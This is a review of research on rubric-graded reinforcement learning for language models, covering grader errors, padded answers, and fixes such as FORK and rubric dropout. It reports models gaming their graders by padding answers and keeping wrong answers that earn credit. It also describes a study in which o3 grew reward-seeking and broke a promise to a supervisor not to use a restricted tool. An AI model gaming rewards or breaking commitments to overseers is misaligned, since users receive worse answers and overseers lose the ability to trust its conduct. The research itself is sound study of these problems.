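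GPT-OSS-120B made far fewer errors than GPT-4o-mini, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. These proportions barely changed during training. The policies seem to have learned to trigger the graders' existing kinds of error more often rather than finding new kinds, although a classification this broad could miss a new exploit within an existing category.

In almost a third of all cases, a criterion joined two requirements and the answer met only one. The instructions already told graders to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, so clearer instructions may not help much. Writing the two requirements as separate criteria would prevent this error and make it harder for a policy to earn full credit for meeting only one of them.

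### Knowing when to stop

If a weak grader does most of its damage late in training, a developer could avoid most of it by stopping in time. The training reward doesn't show when to stop, because it was still at or near its highest value at the end of every run. Calling three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that needs no grader, the *self-internalization gap*.

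They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and let it write ten responses to each test prompt. They then compute how probable the policy finds those same responses with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\log p(\text{response without rubric}) - \log p(\text{response with rubric})\right]$$

Each term is an average per token. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it. The gap is −0.4, so a typical token is $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%, as probable without the rubric as with it. If the gap later narrows to −0.2, the figure rises to 82%, which means the policy has become more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

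In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and came closest to zero within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The gap stopped narrowing partway through training with the weak grader but kept narrowing to the end with the strong one. Longer answers don't explain this pattern, because the medical answers grew more under the weak grader (to 4.1 times their original length) than under the strong one (2.8 times).

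The signal works because the policy can already follow a rubric. When the untrained model could see the medical criteria, the panel scored its answers 0.75. After training, without the criteria in view, no policy in the weak-grader medical run reached 0.38. Much of the shortfall came from missing information about the criteria rather than an inability to meet them. The gap therefore measures only how closely the policy has come to follow the rubric, and can't show that a rubric is bad.

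Another check is to have an independent model grade the trained model's responses. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following prompts with expert-written criteria, using Gemini-3-Flash as the grader. On 81 validation prompts, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect responses from 21 to 30. When they generated new responses and graded them with GPT-5.4-mini, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.243).

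That shrinkage is hard to interpret. The first figure came from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen on the same 81 prompts, which tends to inflate it. The second test also changed both the responses and the grader. The policy may have learned something particular to Gemini-3-Flash, or the original gain may have been partly luck. To separate these explanations, a developer would need both graders to score the same responses on prompts not used to choose the checkpoint.

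### When a modest grader seems to be enough

Gunjal and colleagues found much smaller differences between graders. In their 2025 preprint, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with four graders, both with rubrics (using implicit aggregation) and with direct ratings. The policies' scores in their medical test were:

| Grader | With rubrics | Direct ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.279 | 0.253 | 0.026 |
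| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 0.262 | 0.254 | 0.008 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.001 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 0.267 | 0.220 | 0.047 |

Gunjal and colleagues found that, with a rubric, the smallest grader produced a better policy than graders two and four times its size. They conclude that rubrics help small graders approximate the supervision of larger ones. Rubrics also helped graders of every size tell good answers from deliberately worsened ones, and the smallest graders benefited most.

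But the strongest grader in this table is GPT-4o-mini, which serves as the weak grader in the later Scale AI experiment. The results compare only modest graders, so they don't show what a better one would have added. The order of the Qwen graders also suggests considerable noise, because there is no obvious reason for the 14-billion-parameter model to come last. Rubrics hardly reduced the spread in scores between graders, from 0.034 to 0.029. The researchers also say they did not run a controlled study of reward hacking, and a single final score can't show whether a policy had already passed its peak.

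### Can a policy surpass its grader?

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a grader can be weaker than the policy. The researchers trained a 36-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real code. At each step, the policy proposed several actions, and a grader chose the best one using four human-written criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning, and avoiding errors. The researchers then trained the policy to imitate only the attempts whose final code passed its tests.

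The grader could solve 43% of the test problems itself. Training on attempts selected only by the tests raised a policy's score from 28.0% to 36.6%. The score reached 39.3% when the grader chose among three actions at each step, and 42.6% when it chose among five. A second experiment started with a stronger policy that solved 48.0%, more than the grader. Its score fell to 46.8% with selection by tests alone, but rose to 50.6% when the grader's choices were added.

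The last gain is 13 more problems out of 500. With that many problems, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could account for the difference. The grader also had unusual help, since it could see the correct fix and the tests removed every failed attempt. It only selected examples for the policy to imitate, so the policy could not adapt to the grader's mistakes over hundreds of updates, the way it does in reinforcement learning.

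A policy could surpass its grader even without such help. Suppose a grader picks the better of two styles of answer only 60% of the time, and its errors are independent. Over 100 comparisons, the majority of its verdicts will favor the better style with a probability of about 97%. Training combines many verdicts in a similar way, so the policy can learn a preference that is more reliable than any one of them. But if the grader prefers the worse style 60% of the time, more training makes the policy more likely to learn the wrong preference. How far a policy can improve therefore depends on whether the grader's errors are random or systematic, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

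### Errors among the best responses

As a policy improves, its responses move into the range where the grader has to tell good answers from very good ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show mathematically why errors in this range do the most harm. Developers often reward a policy for high scores but penalize it for moving away from the original model. The policy that balances the two best is

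$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of response $y$, $r(y)$ is its score, and $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the probability of a response that scores 0.95 by about 8,100 times as much as that of a response that scores 0.05. If the grader confuses two bad responses, both remain rare. If it puts a mediocre response at the top, that response becomes common.

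Suppose the true quality of the original model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows the average true quality after training with each of three graders: a perfect one, one that reverses the ranking of the worse half of the responses, and one that reverses the ranking of the better half. A larger $1/\beta$ means that training pushes the policy harder toward high scores.

| $1/\beta$ | Perfect grader | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
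|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The two faulty graders misrank the same number of responses, but the first grader's errors soon stop mattering, while the second's produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed. By the same reasoning, a grader that ranks only the top tenth of responses correctly can eventually train a policy almost as well as a perfect grader can. The calculation assumes that responses of equal quality get equal scores, so it doesn't cover a grader that overrates a particular phrase or style.

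The researchers improved the ranking of strong responses by changing the rubrics while keeping GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. They showed GPT-4.1 two responses to the same prompt and asked it to add criteria that captured the difference. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer must mention the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

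They then measured how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences, separately for pairs of stronger and weaker answers. The last column gives the HealthBench scores of policies trained on medical prompts.

| Rubric | Stronger pairs | Weaker pairs | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% | 0.291 |
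| Refined with one pair of better answers | 45.8% | 66.7% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four pairs of better answers | 49.2% | 68.9% | 0.335 |
| The same, from a wider range of models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 0.351 |

The first rubric's 40.3% accuracy means that it often failed to separate strong answers, not that it was worse than guessing, because ties count as errors. In longer runs, policies trained with the first rubric peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained with the most refined rubrics held their gains until much later. Accuracy on strong pairs doesn't fully explain the results, since the last rubric was slightly less accurate on them than the one above it but trained a better policy.

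### Learning the task or learning the grader

A policy that scores well with an accurate grader may still have learned to do whatever the grader rewards rather than what its developers want. The difference doesn't show in its behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

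Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult software tests. This model is hacking the reward, but it may do so out of habit, with no representation of a grader. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, can behave well as long as it expects good behavior to score highly.

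To separate the two motives, the researchers, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model had learned about its grader:

1. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In these documents, the grader rewards one way of writing a list in code, while users prefer another.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
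3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the first way of writing a list.

If the first copy uses it more, the model is favoring the grader's preference. The documents have to say that the grader and another party want different things, because a model that had learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it and follow it for their sake. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party, either users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

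OpenAI's o3 was tested at several stages of a training run that had included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

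| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the late stage, the model was honest 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only that figure might conclude that training had made the model more honest.

The exact rates depend on the method. At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The researchers also can't rule out that another feature of the documents favored the grader. They tested coding tasks with an automatic grader, so it is unclear whether a policy trained on medical or legal rubrics would develop the same tendency.

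If a model did learn to seek reward, a more accurate grader would reduce undeserved credit but wouldn't remove the tendency, because training can't penalize a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing for reward-seeking during training as well as in the finished model.

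## What happens when the grader is accurate but the criteria are incomplete?

A grader that applies every criterion correctly can still reward the wrong thing, because it scores only what the criteria mention. If a rubric lists the facts a medical reply should contain but few of the ways it could mislead, a policy can raise its score while its replies get worse.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

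*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests this directly by comparing a medical policy trained with the paper's stronger grader against the untrained model on 500 prompts. A reference panel of three frontier models judged each pair of answers. The judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not.

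In the test without the rubric, the judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. The changes in the table come from unrounded ratings.

| Dimension | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
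| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three judges preferred the untrained model on 68% to 73% of prompts. After excluding ties, Mahmoud and colleagues could compare the two majority votes on 432 prompts. On 304 of them (70%), the majority of judges favored the trained policy when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they did not.

A better training grader made the decline smaller but didn't prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. Even the best of these policies, the science policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, won 37.6% of comparisons with its starting point.

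### Why adding content raises the score

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem is the balance between two kinds of criteria. A *presence criterion* rewards a response for containing something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. An *absence criterion* rewards it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from their medical rubrics. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, and the model couldn't classify the rest.

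Suppose a patient asks whether a new headache is serious, and the rubric has a similar balance. A short reply names sudden onset as a warning sign and says when to seek urgent care. A longer reply adds six loosely relevant claims. Three name common causes, two are true remarks about posture and the weather, and one is the false claim that a headache can't be dangerous if it improves with painkillers.

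| Criterion | Weight | Short reply | Longer reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names sudden onset as a warning sign | 5 | Met | Met |
| Says when to seek urgent care | 5 | Met | Met |
| Mentions dehydration | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions eye strain | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions caffeine withdrawal | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests keeping a headache diary | 2 | Not met | Not met |
| Contains no false statements | 2 | Met | Not met |
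| **Score** | | 12/20 = 0.60 | 16/20 = 0.80 |

The grader makes no mistakes here, but training still favors the reply with the dangerous reassurance. To reverse the ranking, the last criterion would need a weight above 6, or more than a quarter of the new total. Even then, only the first false statement would lower the score, because the reply can't fail the same criterion twice. A gate on essential criteria wouldn't help either, since both replies pass it.

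The medical policy changed as these incentives suggest. Weighted by importance, the share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but a policy can add a line about consulting a doctor to any reply, including one with bad advice. The judges without a rubric rated the medical policy's safety slightly lower than before.

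### How strong is the evidence?

No run in that study changed the balance of the criteria, so the evidence for this mechanism is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through eight checkpoints so that differences in difficulty between prompts would not distort the result. When the policy met more presence criteria on a prompt, its response also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more claims (0.44) and to make more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong barely changed with the number of presence criteria met, so the policy apparently made more errors because it made more claims.

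They found a weaker version of the same pattern when they gave the policy HealthBench conversations. The overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24. They consider this consistent with HealthBench's better balance, since 76.1% of its weight is on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria. But that balance can't explain the smaller fall, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's criteria and the judges giving these ratings didn't see them. A more likely reason is that the policy's answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times on the original test prompts.

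The judges without a rubric may also be wrong. Model judges usually favor long responses, but these judges were instructed to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That makes their preference for the shorter answers less convincing than it would otherwise be. No physicians compared the pairs, and the trained policy beat the untrained model on HealthBench's physician-written criteria.

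Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, show how much such instructions matter. They trained several policies on the same medical prompts and had GPT-5.4 compare each one with the untrained model, first with Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and then with instructions from another study. One policy won 20.7% of comparisons under the first set and 88.6% under the second. They didn't test the policy trained with an ordinary rubric reward under the second set, so it is unclear how badly that policy, which won only 3.1% under the first, would do with a differently instructed judge.

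Some of the harm doesn't depend on a judge's taste, though. In one of Ryu and colleagues' examples, a policy trained with the ordinary reward correctly calculated the work done by a force around a circle as 2π. It then added a verification step that wrongly called the force conservative, which would make the work zero. It kept 2π anyway, so it would get full credit on a criterion requiring that answer. The medical policy answered a question about a cough, signed off as "Qwen" and started again, several times. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rubric training halved a model's score on held-out physician criteria, which also suggests real harm. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but not its size.

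### Criteria for what to avoid

An obvious remedy is to add absence criteria, which check that a reply does not have a given fault. These are harder to write because an expert can list the facts a good reply needs, but not every way a reply could be false, bloated or overconfident. Developers can write criteria against tricks they have already seen, as the benchmark paper AdvancedIF did, but a policy may find others.

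The pitfalls in Gunjal and colleagues' model-written rubrics made no difference to the policy's score. This may be because, as they argue, anticipating a policy's worst mistakes often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. Some of the pitfalls may also not have discouraged unwanted content. For example, the one in the sodium bicarbonate rubric penalizes a reply for leaving out a risk, so it works like another presence criterion. HealthBench scores may also understate the benefit of pitfalls, since most of the benchmark's weight is on presence criteria.

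Ryu and colleagues changed the balance directly in two separate runs. In one, they added two generic criteria to every rubric, requiring that every part of the response be necessary and that every claim be correct. In the other, they had a model raise the weights of the existing absence criteria. Neither change had much effect, and both policies won fewer than one in ten comparisons with the untrained model. The policy trained with the generic criteria met a slightly lower share of absence criteria than the one trained with the ordinary reward, 34.0% compared with 37.2%.

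One explanation is that the generic criteria are too strict to provide a training signal. A long response almost always contains an unnecessary sentence, so every response in a group is likely to fail a criterion that forbids them. A criterion that all responses fail doesn't affect the advantages, so raising its weight can't help either.

### Scoring each sentence

Ryu and colleagues had more success with a reward called FORK, which gives partial credit for avoiding unwanted content. It treats the usual rubric score as *recall*, the share of the desired content that a response covers, and adds *precision*, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. The grader works through four steps:

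1. It splits the response into units of about one sentence.
2. It matches each criterion to the units that help to meet it. Every criterion has one point of credit, which those units share equally, so four sentences that repeat the same warning get a quarter of a point each.
3. It sets a threshold for the response and counts a unit as necessary if its total credit reaches that threshold.
4. It checks separately whether each unit is factually correct.

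The reward combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A $\beta$ above 1 gives more weight to recall. If each claim in the headache example takes one sentence, the short reply has two sentences, both necessary and correct, so its precision is 1. The longer reply has eight sentences, of which two are unnecessary and one is false, so its precision is 5/8. With $\beta = 1$, the short reply scores 0.75 and the longer one 0.70, whereas the longer reply scored higher under the rubric alone. With $\beta = 1.25$, which Ryu and colleagues also used, the longer reply again scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.71.

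The table compares policies they trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts. A judge following Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions decided each policy's wins against the untrained model.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Wins | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 46.6 | n/a | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two generic criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
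| Absence criteria reweighted | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Holistic preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The abstract reports that FORK raised the win rate from 10.6% under the original rubric reward to 68.0%, but the 10.6% belongs to the policy with criteria added during training, and the original reward's win rate was 3.1%. In science, where the original reward did less damage, the win rate rose from 38.6% to 61.5%.

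Some of this gain is expected, because the judge's instructions stress the same qualities that FORK rewards. A simpler version, which only asked the grader which sentences were necessary, won 44.0% under these instructions. Under the other instructions it won 84.6%, almost the same as FORK's 84.8%. FORK also didn't make the policy more accurate than it was before training. The policy trained with FORK was rated 4.81 for factual correctness, compared with 4.90 before training and 3.77 for the policy trained with the ordinary reward.

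FORK makes up for missing penalties, but it makes missing requirements more harmful because it uses the rubric to determine what is necessary. If the physicians forgot to mention bleeding in the brain, a correct sentence about it counts as padding and lowers the reward, whereas the ordinary reward would have ignored it.

### Holistic scores and length limits

A holistic score can reflect qualities that nobody wrote down. In the holistic run in the table, the grader compared each response with one from the untrained model on coverage, necessity and correctness together. The reward was 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The policy won almost as often as FORK's but covered much less of the rubric. Such a reward may also provide less signal as the policy improves. If the policy won 95% of comparisons and the outcomes were independent, 44% of groups of 16 would contain only wins.

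That run replaced the rubric score instead of adding to it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* used a holistic score alongside a rubric, and the gains were only about half a point to a point. But the paper's benchmarks didn't measure padding, so a combined reward might improve medical replies more than these gains suggest.

Limiting length is simpler, but the limit has to be tight. Mahmoud and colleagues capped responses at 2,000 tokens, and the medical answers still nearly tripled in length. A tighter cap or a penalty on each word would discourage necessary sentences as much as false ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* avoids this with a narrower rule that sets the reward to zero when a response falls into a repetition loop. That rule might have stopped the cough answer from starting over, but not the six extra claims about headaches.

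Response length also makes progress harder to measure. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with human-written rubrics, which raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 30.0% to 46.4%. After adjustment for length, the win rate did not improve (28.2% before training and 28.0% after).

### Adding criteria during training

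Rezaei and colleagues wanted the rubric to adapt to what the policy does. In their example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Two responses both get full marks, although one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds a true but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid.

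Their method extends the rubric before each update. It pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the paired responses and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight new criteria to the human-written ones.

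Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the criteria in the rubric and some missing ones, whose weights are $w_I$. If $g_U$ is the update direction under the true reward and $g_R$ the direction under the rubric, then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. The last factor is the total weight of the missing criteria, so finding more of them lowers the largest possible error. The argument assumes that each new criterion is one of the true ones, so it would not apply if a model generated plausible but wrong criteria.

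The table gives win rates for the policies trained on general prompts. The ranges cover the two choices of control.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With fixed generic requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
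| With criteria from comparisons | 54.0–55.0 | 30.4–31.5 | 55.7–56.5 |

Criteria from comparisons gave the best results in every column. But their advantage of about eight points over human-written rubrics shrinks to between 2.4 and 3.5 after adjustment for length, and the fixed requirements do nearly as well after the same adjustment. The method also failed to stop padding in Ryu and colleagues' medical test, where its answers averaged 8,736 characters and won 10.6% of comparisons. Some of the new criteria do discourage padding, such as one against listing too many items. But a model comparing two responses may find things to add at least as often as things to leave out.

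Comparisons also can't reveal what both responses lack. The instructions forbid o3-mini to use its own knowledge and require it to base every criterion on one of the two responses. This stops it from inventing requirements, but if neither response mentions bleeding in the brain, no new criterion will cover it. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to answer research questions by searching the web, and brings outside information into the rubrics. According to Ryu and colleagues, the rubrics evolve to address useful content found in searches, as well as undesirable behavior in the policy's latest attempts.

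### Leaving criteria out at random

A rubric can also change without anyone writing new criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly ignore some criteria at each training step, ignoring the same ones for every response in a group. They are concerned about generic criteria that recur across prompts, such as that a response be well organized. A policy can satisfy this criterion on every prompt by opening with a bulleted summary, but with dropout that trick is rewarded less reliably.

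Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. A second version groups similar criteria and drops them as a block, so the requirement is dropped half the time.

Yang and colleagues trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score them on other benchmarks. Dropping about half the criteria raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on HealthBench Hard and from 50.4 to 57.4 on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The best scores during training differed much less, rising from 31.2 to 31.5 on HealthBench Hard and from 67.5 to 69.8 on ResearchQA when criteria were dropped. Developers who stopped training at the right time could therefore get most of the benefit without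 dropping criteria.

This method can't supply a missing criterion. In the headache example, about half the time it would leave out the only criterion that penalizes false statements, and the false claim would then not lower the score.

### When the criteria drift

A rubric that changes during training may stop reflecting what the experts meant. Rezaei and colleagues' human-written rubrics average 10.4 criteria for general prompts and 18.0 for expert ones. If the eight criteria added by a model carry similar weights, they account for about 43% of the reward on general prompts and 31% on expert ones. Shan and Shao's warning about feedback loops applies here. If the model that writes the criteria is biased toward cautious language, it may reward caveats. Caveats could then become more common in the next batch, and the model may add criteria that reward finer distinctions between them.

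Ryu and colleagues provide some evidence that constantly revising the criteria can do harm. In one variant of FORK, a model wrote criteria for unwanted content before training, by comparing responses from an untrained and a trained policy. In another, it rewrote the criteria at every step from the policy's current response. The fixed criteria gave better results on both medical test sets and with both sets of instructions for the judge. On HealthBench, under the first set of instructions, the policy trained with fixed criteria won 32.6% of comparisons and the policy trained with changing criteria won 14.0%. The changing criteria came from single responses rather than from comparisons between policies, which may explain part of the difference.

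Other methods restrict how criteria may change. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) lets a model rewrite a criterion but not its objective or its points. When a penalty no longer distinguishes between responses, the model can widen it to catch milder cases, as long as the new wording still covers every response the old wording did. A penalty for failing to recommend urgent care might then also apply to a reply that says only "see someone soon". Repeated widening could still lead to penalties for replies that a physician would accept.

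*MetaRubric* (2026) leaves the wording alone and adjusts the weights:

$$w_k = \omega_h\, e^{\tau_g}$$

The base weight $\omega_h$ depends on whether criterion $k$ is a nice-to-have, a should-have, a must-have, or a contraindication. Contraindications have the largest base weight. The adjustment $\tau_g$ applies to a group of similar criteria and rises when the policy keeps failing them. An adjustment of 0.5 multiplies the weight by 1.65. A grading pass separate from the training reward measures those failures, so the policy can't influence the weights just by fooling the training grader.

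Developers can also check for drift by testing the policy against fixed expert criteria. Rezaei and colleagues did this with held-out prompts and human-written rubrics. Adding criteria during training raised the score from 61.0 to about 63 on general prompts and from 39.2 to about 41.5 on expert ones, so the policy had not moved away from what people had asked for. But if the fixed criteria mostly require content to be present, a policy that pads its answers will also pass.

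## Can models write the criteria, or are experts needed?

A training run needs thousands of rubrics, and few developers can pay physicians or lawyers to write them all, so many of the experiments described so far used rubrics written by a language model. How much this weakens the reward depends on what information the model is given when it writes them, and on whether a good response does what the prompt literally asks.

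### Human and model criteria on the same pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on RubricBench, the set of 1,147 difficult response pairs. Each model chose the better response in each pair without criteria, with criteria it had written itself, and with criteria written by people. Only the criteria differed between these conditions. The table shows how often each model chose the response that people preferred.

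| Grader | No criteria | Own criteria | Human criteria | Gain over own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |

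Human-written criteria added 22 to 28 points. When the models wrote their own criteria first, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved considerably, but the other six gained less than seven points.

More computation didn't close the gap. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed near 57%. Having the models refine their criteria changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

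Poor grading can't explain the gap either, because human annotators also did worse with model-written criteria. On a sample of 100 pairs, they picked the preferred response 92% of the time with human-written criteria and 61% of the time with criteria written by Gemini.

The model-written criteria differed a great deal from the human ones. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods of generating criteria, which missed between 46% and 74% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria these methods produced matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call this second figure a hallucination rate, which makes it sound worse than it is, because a match had to check the same thing at the same level of detail. A sensible criterion that the annotators hadn't written therefore counted as a hallucination. When another model rated how necessary each criterion was, it put 18% of the model-written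 criteria and 10% of the human ones in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements. The omissions are therefore probably the more serious fault.

### Taking the request literally

The unrealistic request for code that translates every SQL query, which a grader misjudged even with human criteria, also shows how the criteria themselves can go wrong. The user wanted Java code that converts queries for the database MongoDB and handles "all the cases". The two sets of criteria treat the problem very differently:

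| Human criteria | Model-written criteria |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges that covering all cases is unrealistic | Treats covering all cases as mandatory |
| States which queries the code supports and which it excludes | Requires particular software libraries that the user didn't ask for |
| Implements the conversion for the supported queries | Requires a particular programming pattern |

One response offered a partial converter and claimed that it handled everything. The other explained that full coverage wasn't feasible and proposed code for a limited set of queries. The human criteria favored the second response. The model-written criteria favored the first, because it passed more of the implementation checks and the honest response failed the requirement to be complete. (The paper describes the responses differently in its example of the grading failure, so the details are best read as an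 illustration.)

Another user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gave no interest rate. The human-written criteria required a response to notice the missing rate, ask for it, and avoid a calculation based on a guess. The model-written criteria checked the arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% scored higher than one that asked for the rate. A third user wanted fetishistic content about a real singer. The human-written criteria required a refusal, while the model-written criteria checked whether the response supplied the requested details.

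In all three cases, the best response does something other than what the prompt asks. The models had turned the wording of the prompt into a checklist, with no criterion for whether to fulfil the request at all. This may be why the gap was largest on safety prompts. Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly in 91% of the safety pairs with human criteria but in only 25% with its own, which is much worse than guessing.

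### Hard pairs and careful annotators

The gap of 22 to 28 points would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult and often misleading pairs, so a rubric that missed the central requirement did especially badly.

The human criteria also received more care. Two annotators wrote criteria independently for each prompt, a senior reviewer merged them, and the team tried some of the merged criteria on other responses. The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields. The benchmark therefore compares careful human work with automatic prompting, and provides little evidence about what a physician or lawyer would add.

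The annotators saw only the instruction, not the responses, so they could not tailor the criteria to the preferred answer. But a developer has no reason to impose this restriction. An expert who sees the policy's mistakes can write criteria that target them.

The benchmark also doesn't train a policy. Choosing between two very different responses is not the same as ranking sixteen attempts by one model.

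### The same comparison in training

In an experiment on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy with the physicians' own criteria and two with model-written criteria. For one of those two, the model that wrote the criteria could see a reference answer.

| Source of the criteria | Score on held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| No criteria, direct rating | 23.9% |
| Model, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
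| Physicians | 34.8% |
| Model, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The criteria the model wrote unaided produced about three quarters of the improvement that the physicians' criteria did (8.1 versus 10.9 points). When the model was given a reference answer, its criteria did at least as well as the physicians'. The test should have favored the physicians' criteria, because the held-out conversations were also scored with HealthBench's physician-written criteria.

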